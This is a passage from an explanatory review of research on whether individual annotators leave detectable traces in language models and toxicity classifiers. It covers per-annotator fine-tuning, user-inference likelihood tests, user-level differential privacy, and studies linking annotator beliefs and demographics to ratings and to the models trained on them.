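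They then trained each adapter further with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimisation. It needs pairs of responses to the same item: one by the target annotator, say Ana, which the model should favour, and one by another annotator, which it should reject. For each pair, training lowers

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(z_{\text{Ana}}) - r(z_{\text{other}}))}}, \qquad r(z) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}.$$

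This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but the score $r(z)$ now measures how much more probable response $z$ has become since the first round of fine-tuning. $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference between the two responses' scores counts. Ana's response is the preferred one only because she wrote it, not because anyone judged it to be better.

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for every word of Ana's explanation, including words anyone would use about that item. In a preference pair, the words both responses share largely cancel out, so the model learns mostly from the differences. On VariErr, both responses also needed the same label, so the model couldn't succeed just by learning which labels Ana tends to choose. On R2, the two scores could differ by at most one point.

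To test the results, Chen and colleagues averaged the models' outputs for new items in groups of twenty and gave the averages to a classifier trained on the human annotations. The table shows the average probability the classifier assigned to the intended annotator.

| Method | VariErr, Qwen3 | VariErr, Llama 3.2 | R2, Qwen3 | R2, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, only an identifier in the prompt | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.255 |
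| 50 of the annotator's examples in the prompt | 0.344 | 0.295 | 0.809 | 0.871 |
| One adapter shared by all four annotators | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.800 | 0.305 |
| A separate adapter for each annotator | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| The same, after preference optimisation | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.964 | 0.985 |

The classifier scored 0.951 on VariErr and 0.991 on R2 for the annotators' own explanations, so the separate adapters' explanations were nearly as recognisable as the human ones. The classifier had an advantage with the human explanations because its training data included them. A stricter classifier, trained without the test items, scored 0.889 for the human VariErr annotators and 0.805 and 0.873 for the two models' separate adapters before preference optimisation.

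Preference optimisation added little. When Chen and colleagues resampled the test items, the gain on R2 was unlikely to be chance for either model, but the gain on VariErr was less certain. Outputs can also become easier to attribute to an annotator without becoming more like that annotator's writing. After preference optimisation, Llama's outputs on R2 were easier to attribute, but their style features had moved further from the human ones. When Chen and colleagues dropped the requirement that paired responses share a label or have similar scores, some models became slightly more recognisable than the real annotators.

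Single outputs remained hard to attribute to an annotator. Chen and colleagues showed another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, one output and the four human annotations of the same item, and asked which annotation the output most resembled. On VariErr, it picked the intended annotator for 30% to 33% of Qwen's outputs and 28% to 30% of Llama's, compared with 25% for guessing. On R2, it was right 51% to 56% of the time.

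Two people also assessed the outputs for 50 VariErr items, deciding whether each explanation was coherent, fitted the item and was plausible for the intended annotator. Of the 200 explanations from each method, one assessor accepted 92 from preference optimisation, 91 from plain fine-tuning and 90 from prompting. The other accepted 91, 87 and 54. This is some evidence that fine-tuning works better than prompting, but almost none that preference optimisation improves on plain fine-tuning. The assessors judged quality and resemblance to the annotator in a single verdict, so the results don't show how close the resemblance was.

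The separate adapters nevertheless come close to direct proof of attribution. Each model started from the same weights and was trained on nearly the same items, but with a different person's annotations. Before training, its outputs were no more like the intended annotator's than expected by chance. Afterwards, they were much more like that person's than the other three's. Resampling the test items doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated, but differences this large in both models and both datasets are unlikely to come from chance variation in training.

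However, these individual traces appeared under the most favourable conditions. Each adapter learned only from one person's examples and was trained to imitate that person. There were also only four people to choose between, and telling one annotator from 39 others would be much harder.

The shared adapter is closer to how developers normally train models. It learned from all four annotators' work and received an identifier showing whose response to produce. On VariErr, its outputs were barely recognisable as the intended person's. On R2, Qwen's outputs differed clearly between annotators and Llama's didn't, so the result depends on the model as well as the data. Sarumi and colleagues also trained shared models, with an identifier and some personal details for each VariErr annotator. They compared the generated explanations with the intended annotator's own, but not with the other three annotators',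 so the similarity they found could come from the item. Their models' high label accuracy isn't evidence of a trace either, because the prompts contained the labels the annotator had chosen.

Developers usually leave identifiers out altogether. A model that fits such pooled data perfectly would reproduce a mixture,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_a w_a\, p_a(y \mid x),$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that annotator $a$ would write response $y$ to item $x$, and $w_a$ is that annotator's share of the responses. If Ana wrote a quarter of the explanations, about a quarter of the model's explanations would resemble hers, with nothing to mark which ones. If she wrote one in a thousand, the trace would be a very slight increase in the probability of her favourite phrases.

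## Testing a finished model for one writer's text

The likelihood test is the most direct way to measure one writer's trace in a model. It checks whether training slightly increased the probability the model assigns to that writer's text. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) use the test to decide whether a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular person's writing, which they call user inference. The tester needs some fresh text by that person, but none of the training text. Kandpal and colleagues treat user inference both as a privacy risk and as a check that developers could run before releasing a model.

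### Comparing two probabilities

A high probability proves little by itself. Any language model gives "Thanks, see you Monday" a high probability and a list of rare surnames a low one, whoever wrote them. This is why the test needs a reference model, which is usually the base model. For $m$ fresh texts $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$, the statistic is

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})},$$

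where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the whole text and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. If fine-tuning made one of Ana's emails 20 times as probable and another five times, the logarithms are 3.0 and 1.6, and the statistic is 2.3.

The tester concludes that Ana contributed if the statistic is above some threshold. Zero would be a poor threshold, because fine-tuning on emails is likely to make most emails more probable, including those of people who did not contribute. To choose a better threshold, the tester also needs fresh text from people who did not contribute.

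### The writer's share and distinctiveness

Kandpal and colleagues worked out how large the statistic should be in an idealised case. They assume that the fine-tuned model has learned the exact mixture of everyone's writing, and that the reference model has learned the exact mixture without one writer, $u$. If $u$ supplied a share $\alpha_u$ of the data, the average of the statistic over many texts, $\bar T$, lies between two bounds:

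$$\log \alpha_u + \mathrm{KL}(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u}) \;<\; \bar T \;\le\; \alpha_u\, \chi^2(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u})$$

$D_u$ is the distribution of $u$'s texts and $D_{-u}$ is that of everyone else's. Both divergences measure how far apart the two are, and both are zero if $u$ writes exactly like the others:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)} - 1$$

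The lower bound holds because the mixture includes $u$'s own distribution with weight $\alpha_u$, so the fine-tuned model gives every text $x$ a probability of at least $\alpha_u D_u(x)$. Dividing by $D_{-u}(x)$, taking logarithms and averaging over $u$'s texts gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows from $\log(1+t) \le t$.

The lower bound is positive once the KL divergence exceeds $\log(1/\alpha_u)$. For the annotator who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, that threshold is about 1.4 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). On a geometric average, that person's texts would have to be about four times as probable under their own distribution as under the others'. For one of 380 people who contributed equally, the divergence must exceed 5.9 nats, which corresponds to a factor of 380. These thresholds apply to a whole text, so a writer who differs from the others by 0.06 nats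 per word would reach 6 nats in a 100-word answer but only 0.6 in a ten-word one.

A trace can exist even when the lower bound is negative. Suppose Ana ends half her answers with "hope that helps", the others end 1% of theirs that way, and she writes like them in every other respect. Her KL divergence is 1.6 nats. With a 24% share, her statistic would average 1.21. With a share of one in 380, the lower bound is −4.3 and the true average is 0.06, just under the upper bound of 0.064. At that share, the trace increases the probability of a typical text by 6%. A real model's errors could easily hide an increase that small, and nobody would notice it by reading the model's answers.

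### Emails, comments and news sites

None of the writers in the experiments were paid annotators. Kandpal and colleagues used Reddit comments, news articles, emails from the energy company Enron and, in a supplementary test, abstracts of scientific preprints. They treated each news website as a single writer and attributed each abstract to its first author, who may not have written it.

They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model with 125 million parameters, on texts from half the writers in each dataset and kept the other half for comparison. They held back 10% of each writer's texts for the test. The reference model was GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen contributor gets a higher statistic than a randomly chosen non-contributor, so guessing gives 50%. The last two columns show the share of contributors detected when the threshold wrongly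 flags 1% or 5% of non-contributors.

| Dataset | Writers | Median texts per writer | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 | 279 | 88% | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| News sites | 2,839 | 87 | 66% | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Preprint abstracts | 16,511 | 30 | 57% | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 144 | 56% | 1.5% | 7.1% |

The order of the Enron, news and Reddit results fits the bounds. With half of the writers in the training set, the average Enron employee supplied about 1.5% of the data, the average news site 0.07% and the average Reddit user 0.04%. Emails also contain names, addresses and signatures, which make them easier to tell apart. Another result also fits the bounds. When Kandpal and colleagues enlarged the Reddit dataset from four months of comments to six, which nearly doubled the number of writers, the AUROC fell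 from 60% to 56%.

Even the Enron result would be weak evidence about any one person. The Enron data included 68 contributors and 68 non-contributors, so a 1% false-alarm rate allowed no false alarms. Under that limit, the test detected three contributors. With up to three false alarms allowed, it detected 19. On Reddit, it did little better than flagging people at random.

The news result is partly an artefact. About 11% of the articles were exact copies of others from the same site, often subscription notices or other standard text, so some of the "fresh" articles had probably been in the training data. Without the copies, the AUROC was 59%. The other datasets had no exact copies. The test also can't separate style from subject matter, so if Ana's colleagues contributed emails about the same projects as hers, she might look like a contributor even if she wasn't one.

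More text from each writer helped less than it did with the VariErr explanations. For news sites, AUROC rose from 62% with one article to 68% with 50. One likely reason is that averaging evens out the differences between a writer's texts, but not the differences in how much the fine-tuning happens to suit each writer.

Kandpal and colleagues also followed the models during training. The prediction error on new texts kept falling for contributors while it rose for non-contributors, and the AUROC closely tracked the gap between the two groups. So the models were learning something about the contributors that extended beyond the texts they had trained on. On the news data, the AUROC reached 95% of its final value after 5% of the training, so stopping training early would not prevent this learning. A GPT-Neo model ten times as large predicted the news articles better, but its AUROC was almost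 the same, at 65.3% against 65.8% for the smaller model.

### A phrase planted in every text

In another experiment, Kandpal and colleagues copied a short passage from one text by each real writer and inserted it at a random place in all of that writer's texts. On the news data, a passage of five tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the AUROC from 63% to 69%. On Reddit, a passage of ten tokens raised it from 56% to 65%.

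This is good evidence that a repeated habit can leave an individual trace, because the planted phrase was the only systematic change to these writers' texts. An annotator who ends every answer with the same sentence resembles these writers, but most habits are less regular and would probably have a smaller effect.

### Limiting one person's influence

The bounds suggest that reducing each person's share of the data would make their text harder to detect. In the news data, for writers whose articles contained a planted ten-token phrase, cutting each writer's contribution from 100 articles to five lowered the AUROC from 77% to nearly 50%. But capping contributions is only practical when there are many contributors. In CommonsenseQA, where five people wrote 70% of the questions, a cap would remove most of the dataset.

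Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead. The developer limits how far each contribution can move the model during training and adds random noise. In the person-level version, usually called user-level, the guarantee covers everything one person contributed. For any set $A$ of possible trained models,

$$P(M_{\text{with}} \in A) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M_{\text{without}} \in A) + \delta,$$

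and the same holds with the two models exchanged. $M_{\text{with}}$ and $M_{\text{without}}$ are the models trained with and without that person's data, $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose the test would wrongly flag Ana in 1% of training runs that left out her work. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it could flag her in at most about 2.7% of runs that included it, and with $\varepsilon = 3$, about 20%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing, although the noise may still make detection harder in practice.

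Kandpal and colleagues tested only the weaker, example-level version, which protects single texts. On the Enron emails, it lowered the AUROC from 88% to between 65% and 68%, depending on $\varepsilon$, but it also made the model much worse at predicting emails. A model trained without protection did better after a third of one pass through the data than a model trained with the weakest protection. The protected models may therefore have revealed less partly because they had learned less. With no false alarms allowed, the test detected six or seven contributors with protection and three without it, but these numbers are too small to show that protection made contributors easier to detect.

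In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that example-level protection is uneven when people contribute different amounts. The most prolific annotators, whose traces are likely to be strongest, get the least protection.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of protecting all of a person's texts together. One samples individual texts, limits the effect of each, and adds enough noise to cover all the texts from one person. The other samples people, averages the effects of each person's texts, and limits that average before adding noise. The second usually gave better models. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) reports that both methods improved on the base model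 in tests with a 350-million-parameter model.

Those experiments used datasets with up to hundreds of thousands of people. Kandpal and colleagues consider the roughly 150 people in the Enron dataset too few for person-level privacy, and even 3,000 rather few. Many annotation projects employ only a few dozen people, and the noise needed to hide one annotator among 40 would also obscure much of what the other 39 wrote.

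### From ordinary writers to annotators

Annotators who work in small pools should be easier to detect than Reddit users. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the written answers, a larger share than the average Enron employee's. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, suggests that small groups of annotators, such as the fewer than 20 who worked on Llama 2, could be easier targets for privacy attacks.

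But the Enron result carries over only if the developer trained the model to reproduce the annotators' own wording, the annotators still write distinctively after following the same instructions, and the trace remains after any later training, such as RLHF. An annotator's answers are also unlikely to contain a signature or the names of colleagues. The tester needs comparable text from people who didn't contribute, as well as fresh text from the annotator of the same kind as the training data, since Ana's private emails may not resemble the answers she writes at work.

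The test's accuracy also depends on the reference model. When Kandpal and colleagues replaced the original GPT-Neo with GPT-2, a model of similar size, the AUROC on the Enron emails fell from 88% to 74%. Someone testing a commercial model may not have access to its base model, or even to the probabilities it assigns to a text.

Nobody appears to have published a user-inference test on paid annotators, or on a language model much larger than these. The related-work survey in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) cites only one study of whether a particular person's data was used to fine-tune a large language model. Membership inference tests, which check whether one specific text was in the training data, give some idea of what to expect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that such tests often fail on large base models but work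 much better on fine-tuned ones, which train repeatedly on far less data. It also cites evidence that training only a small adapter may reduce memorisation.

Tests that infer whether a person contributed to preference data also seem to be missing. The nearest work, *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a model trained on a particular pair of responses. It used Mistral-7B and pairs of answers from a question-and-answer site, where users' votes decided which answer was preferred. The test's AUROC was 93% when the model trained directly on the pairs. It was 52% when the pairs were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, because the language model itself never trained on them. On an easier task, writing positive film reviews, direct training gave only 56%. None of these figures is evidence of an individual trace, since a pair looks the same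 whoever chose between the responses.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study how to protect the people who make such choices. A simple method flips some of the recorded choices at random. To protect a person who made $m$ comparisons, the developer keeps each true choice with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/m}}{1+e^{\varepsilon/m}}.$$

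With $\varepsilon = 3$, the probability that a recorded choice matches the person's real one is 95% for someone who made a single comparison, but 51.5%, close to chance, for someone who made 50. Zhang and colleagues' method adds noise during training instead. In a summarisation task with 1,800 people and 50 comparisons each, GPT-4 judged that a model trained this way with $\varepsilon = 3$ beat the model from before preference training only 39% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 8$, it won 63% of the time. They measured the quality of the models but didn't test whether anyone could detect a participant in a model trained without the protection.

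Some recent models have no annotator to detect at the preference-data stage. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, built their preference data: other models and early versions of OLMo 2 wrote the responses, and GPT-4o scored them.

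## Toxicity ratings: annotators' beliefs and the classifiers that resemble them

A toxicity rating contains none of the annotator's own words, so the likelihood test does not apply. Any trace the rating leaves in a model must come from the annotator's judgment about which posts are harmful. For some kinds of post, these judgments vary strongly with annotators' beliefs, but there is much less evidence that those beliefs affect classifiers trained on the ratings.

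### Fifteen posts and 641 annotators

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of American annotators. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearwords, such as a question about why there is no white history month. Another five were everyday tweets in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among but not limited to Black Americans. The last five, which included a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords but attacked no group.

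After rating the posts, the annotators answered questions that measured seven attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs used five statements, including "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States." Two other scales measured support for unrestricted offensive speech and the belief that hate speech harms minorities. The remaining four covered traditional values, insistence on correct English, empathy and altruism.

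The table shows how strongly each characteristic correlated with an annotator's average rating for each kind of post. A dash means the correlation wasn't significant.

| Annotator characteristic | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Posts with swearwords, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 | – |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.528 | – | – |
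| Support for offensive speech | −0.467 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.441 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.441 | 0.076 (borderline) | 0.171 |
| Empathy | 0.286 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.237 | – | 0.252 |
| Insistence on correct English | −0.167 | – | 0.106 |

Annotators' racist beliefs account for 33% of the variation (the squared correlation) in their ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find them more offensive. Black annotators found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

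The attitudes in the table are strongly correlated. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech is harmful, so the study doesn't show which of them affected the ratings. The belief questions also resemble some of the posts. One post claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and someone who thinks discrimination is over is unlikely to call that racist. Whatever the reason, the ratings differ, so a dataset rated only by people with such beliefs would contain different labels.

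### Six ratings per post

The second study was closer to the way researchers build real datasets. Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from two existing collections and had 173 annotators rate them. Each post received six ratings: two from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators. After they removed ratings from people who failed an attention check, each annotator had contributed about 18. This time, they measured each attitude with a single question.

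The links were much weaker for the anti-Black posts. The coefficient for racist beliefs and racism ratings was −0.185, and the one for belief in the harm of hate speech was 0.154. Politics, empathy and altruism no longer had a significant effect.

These are regression coefficients, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier correlations, and some of the drop comes from how Sap and colleagues measured the ratings. In the first study they averaged each person's ratings of five posts, which cancels out some of the noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one annotator's ratings of any two anti-Black posts, and every post is equally related to the belief, then the correlation for a single rating is

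$$r_1 = r_5\sqrt{\frac{1+4\rho}{5}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, for example, the correlation of −0.574 for an average of five posts would be only −0.41 for one post. A classifier is trained on ratings of single posts, so the weaker correlation is more relevant to what it could learn. Measuring each belief with one question adds more noise.

The links didn't weaken in the same way for AAE posts, which conservative annotators rated as more racist (0.206) and more offensive (0.143), both significant results. However, the AAE posts in this study could also contain swearwords and slurs. When Sap and colleagues looked only at posts with a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, the coefficient linking conservative politics to racism ratings rose to 0.465. Part of the difference may therefore reflect reactions to that word rather than to the dialect. The annotators' race and gender had no significant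 effect on the ratings of any kind of post.

Other research also finds that personal characteristics have a limited effect. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports significant labelling differences for 16 of 29 social and demographic attributes, but most were mild or moderate. The largest differences occurred where the groups agreed least.

Label aggregation can reduce or increase such differences. If a share $p$ of a pool's annotators would call a post racist, the chance that a majority of three randomly chosen annotators would is $p^2(3-2p)$. Suppose the share is 80% in one pool and 60% in another. The majority label would be "racist" about 90% of the time in the first pool and 65% in the second, so the gap grows from 20 points to 25. For a more obviously racist post, with shares of 95% and 85%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to about five. Annotators' beliefs are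 therefore most likely to affect the aggregated labels of contested posts.

### Comparing Perspective with new annotators

Sap and colleagues also looked for signs of annotators' beliefs in the scores from Perspective, a widely used service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. In October 2021 they collected scores for the 571 posts in their second study. For each attitude, they split their annotators into those above and below the average and checked which group's ratings correlated better with Perspective's scores.

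On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.22 higher for women than for men, and 0.14 higher for annotators who insist on correct English than for other annotators. It was 0.08 higher for white annotators than for Black annotators, but this difference wasn't significant at the 5% level.

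None of these annotators had labelled Perspective's training data, so the comparison can show only that Perspective's ratings are closer to some annotators' ratings than to others'. It cannot show what the people who labelled that data believed. Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot study.

Even the resemblance is uncertain for anti-Black posts. The paper makes 80 comparisons, covering ten characteristics, four kinds of post and two kinds of rating, and mentions no correction for running so many. Thirteen have a p-value below 0.05, while chance would produce about four, so Perspective probably resembles some annotators more than others. But only one of the 20 comparisons for anti-Black posts has a p-value below 0.1, and chance would produce about two. The difference also disappears when annotators rate how offensive the posts are, which is closer to what Perspective was designed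 to score.

Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts in the same way as annotators high in racist beliefs. A correlation can't establish this, because it ignores how high the ratings are overall. If one group rates three posts 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 correlate perfectly with both groups' ratings. A correlation also depends on how much the ratings vary. If annotators low in racist beliefs gave nearly every anti-Black post the top rating, the remaining variation would be mostly noise, and no classifier's scores could correlate strongly with it.

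If Perspective relies on surface features, that could also explain the resemblance, whatever its annotators believed. A classifier that relies heavily on insults and swearwords will give a low toxicity score to a politely worded racist post, and so will a person who agrees with the post. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Perspective tends to miss hatred that depends on background knowledge and to flag AAE and reclaimed slurs too often. They think this pattern suggests that it does rely on surface features.

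Outsiders can't settle the matter because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective's biases "measurable but not explicable". Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The comparison by Sap and colleagues therefore applies only to the version they used in 2021.

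Perspective will keep running until 31 December 2026 and then close, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare them with ratings from new groups of annotators. To find out where Perspective's biases came from, researchers would also need to know who annotated the training data and what instructions they followed. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its annotation guidelines and documentation.

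Perspective's influence will outlast the service. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Its annotators could have left a trace in those models by influencing which text the researchers removed.

### Training classifiers on men's and women's ratings

To test whether annotators' judgments pass into a classifier, researchers have to retrain it on other people's labels. They can do this with data from Wikipedia Detox, a project that Perspective partly grew out of. Several people labelled each comment, taken from Wikipedia discussion pages, and many of these annotators gave their gender, age and education.

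Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, used the toxicity ratings to train 30 simple classifiers based on single words and word pairs. Ten learned from men's ratings, ten from women's and ten from a balanced mixture. All 30 trained on comments that both men and women had rated. For each comment, Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings at random, with replacement, from the relevant group and averaged them.

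They then tested the classifiers on new comments. The table gives the true positive rate, the share of comments labelled toxic that the classifiers also flagged.

| Training ratings | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Men's | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The result changed by 0.01 depending on whether the classifiers learned from men's or women's ratings, and by 0.04 depending on whose labels they were tested against. So the classifiers carried little or no trace of the annotators' gender, although both kinds matched men's judgments better than women's. Their true positive rate was lower on women's labels, which means they missed more of the comments that women called toxic. There was no similar gap for acceptable comments. Binns and colleagues describe the difference as more false positives on women's labels, but missed toxic comments are false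 negatives.

Using ten ratings per comment made the experiment look more balanced than it was. Each comment had about ten annotators, and only 29% of all annotators were women, so ten draws from the women's ratings would usually repeat the judgments of about three people, compared with five or six for the men. An average based on fewer people is noisier and harder for any classifier to match, which could explain some of the lower scores on women's labels.

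The classifiers also had little difference between men's and women's ratings to learn. On average, women's toxicity scores were only 0.043 points lower than men's on a five-category scale.

### Language, age and education

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, ran a better-controlled version with labels for personal attacks. They compared men with women, native with non-native English speakers, people under 30 with older people, and people with at most a high school education with those who had more. In each comparison, both groups labelled the same comments, and each label combined the judgments of six people from one group. The training sets contained between 2,038 and 6,782 comments.

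For each group, they trained 20 classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and chose a new random set of six annotators per comment each time. The table gives the average F1 scores. "First" and "second" refer to the order of the groups in the left-hand column.

| Groups compared | Trained on first, tested on first | Trained on first, tested on second | Trained on second, tested on first | Trained on second, tested on second |
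|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.859 |
| Native, non-native speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| Under 30, over 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.858 | 0.870 |
| Up to high school, beyond | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.839 | 0.830 |

On a test set with labels from both groups, the male and female classifiers didn't differ significantly (p = 0.83), but the other three comparisons showed significant differences (p ≤ 0.001). The comments and the number of labels were the same for both groups, so these differences must come from the labels, which is evidence that annotator groups leave a trace in the classifiers.

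But the classifiers trained on a group's labels weren't always the best at matching that group's judgments. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels matched non-native speakers' judgments better than those trained on non-native speakers' labels (0.818 against 0.786). Similarly, classifiers trained on less educated annotators' labels matched the labels of both education groups better than those trained on more educated annotators' labels.

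Averaging the scores in the table separates these general differences from any advantage in predicting one's own group. The average is higher when the training and test labels came from the same group than when they came from different groups, by 0.004 for gender, 0.007 for first language, 0.008 for education and 0.016 for age. Al Kuwatly and colleagues don't test whether these small advantages are real.

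One likely reason for the larger general differences is that some groups label more comments as attacks. Classifiers trained on labels from either native speakers or less educated annotators found more attacks in every test set, with false alarm rates similar to those of the other classifiers. Cleaner labels are a less convincing explanation for the first-language difference, because native speakers agreed with one another slightly less than non-native speakers did.

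All 20 classifiers for a group used the same comments and drew on the same limited set of annotators. The small p-values can therefore show a consistent difference between these particular groups, but not whether other native speakers, for example, would produce the same result.

The experiments by Al Kuwatly and colleagues and by Binns and colleagues largely agree on gender, although Al Kuwatly and colleagues believe that Binns and colleagues found a difference between men and women, and contrast their own result with it. Binns and colleagues did find differences in the ratings, but the classifiers trained on them performed almost identically.

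### When similar averages hide disagreement

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide disagreements about particular comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from three pools of American annotators: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control group who identified as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments.

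The pools' average ratings differed very little. The control pool's odds of giving a comment a higher toxicity rating were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. Yet for about 12% of comments, the average rating of either specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions about equally often, so they largely cancelled out. Comments that mentioned African American or LGBTQ people made up 71% of those with large differences and 49% of those with none.

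Some of these differences would also occur between two sets of five annotators from the same pool, so without that comparison, the 12% can't be attributed to identity. But a real disagreement could follow the same pattern, and two classifiers could then have nearly equal accuracy while treating comments about a particular group very differently.

None of these experiments trained separate classifiers for annotators with different beliefs, even though beliefs predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts better than race or gender did. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. They measured annotators' attitudes with three psychological surveys and found that these attitudes affected how well classifiers could predict the annotators' labels. However, a group's labels may be harder to predict because they are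 less consistent, so this result isn't evidence that the classifiers had learned the group's beliefs.

### Ratings of chatbot responses

Researchers have recently done similar experiments with chatbots, whose responses can change with the ratings they train on. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender, and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

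Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black annotators rated them as more emotionally aware than white annotators did. But people in the same group also disagreed. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. They used equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a language model to favour preferred responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the new responses, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

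| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Average difference between the models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's compared with men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White compared with Black annotators' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

Women judged more of the original responses to be toxic and, as one would expect, models trained on their ratings wrote less toxic responses. The effects were limited to the quality the annotators had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware.

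These differences are small compared with the effect of the training itself. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings. How disagreement was handled also mattered more than the annotators' gender. When Ali and colleagues replaced the separate ratings of each response with a majority vote, the reduction fell to 0.158. A majority vote leaves fewer training examples, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings also leaves only one label per response and it reduced toxicity by 0.229.

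The experiment provides more direct evidence of group traces than the Perspective comparison, because the models' behaviour changed with the people who supplied the ratings. But each person saw only five responses, so even with equal numbers of ratings, the groups may have rated partly different responses, which could explain some of the difference. The p-values combine results from seven models trained on the same people's ratings. They suggest that the differences don't depend on one language model, but not that a new sample of women and men would produce them again. All the prompts were about gender, a subject on which men and women may be especially likely to disagree, so a chatbot trained on ratings of everyday conversations might show a smaller difference.

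## Predicting one annotator's labels: identifiers against demographics

On average, women rated chatbot responses as more toxic than men did, but this difference does little to predict how a particular woman will label the next response. Her own earlier labels may predict it better. Researchers test this by giving a model each annotator's identifier, demographic profile or both, and checking how well it predicts that person's labels for new texts.

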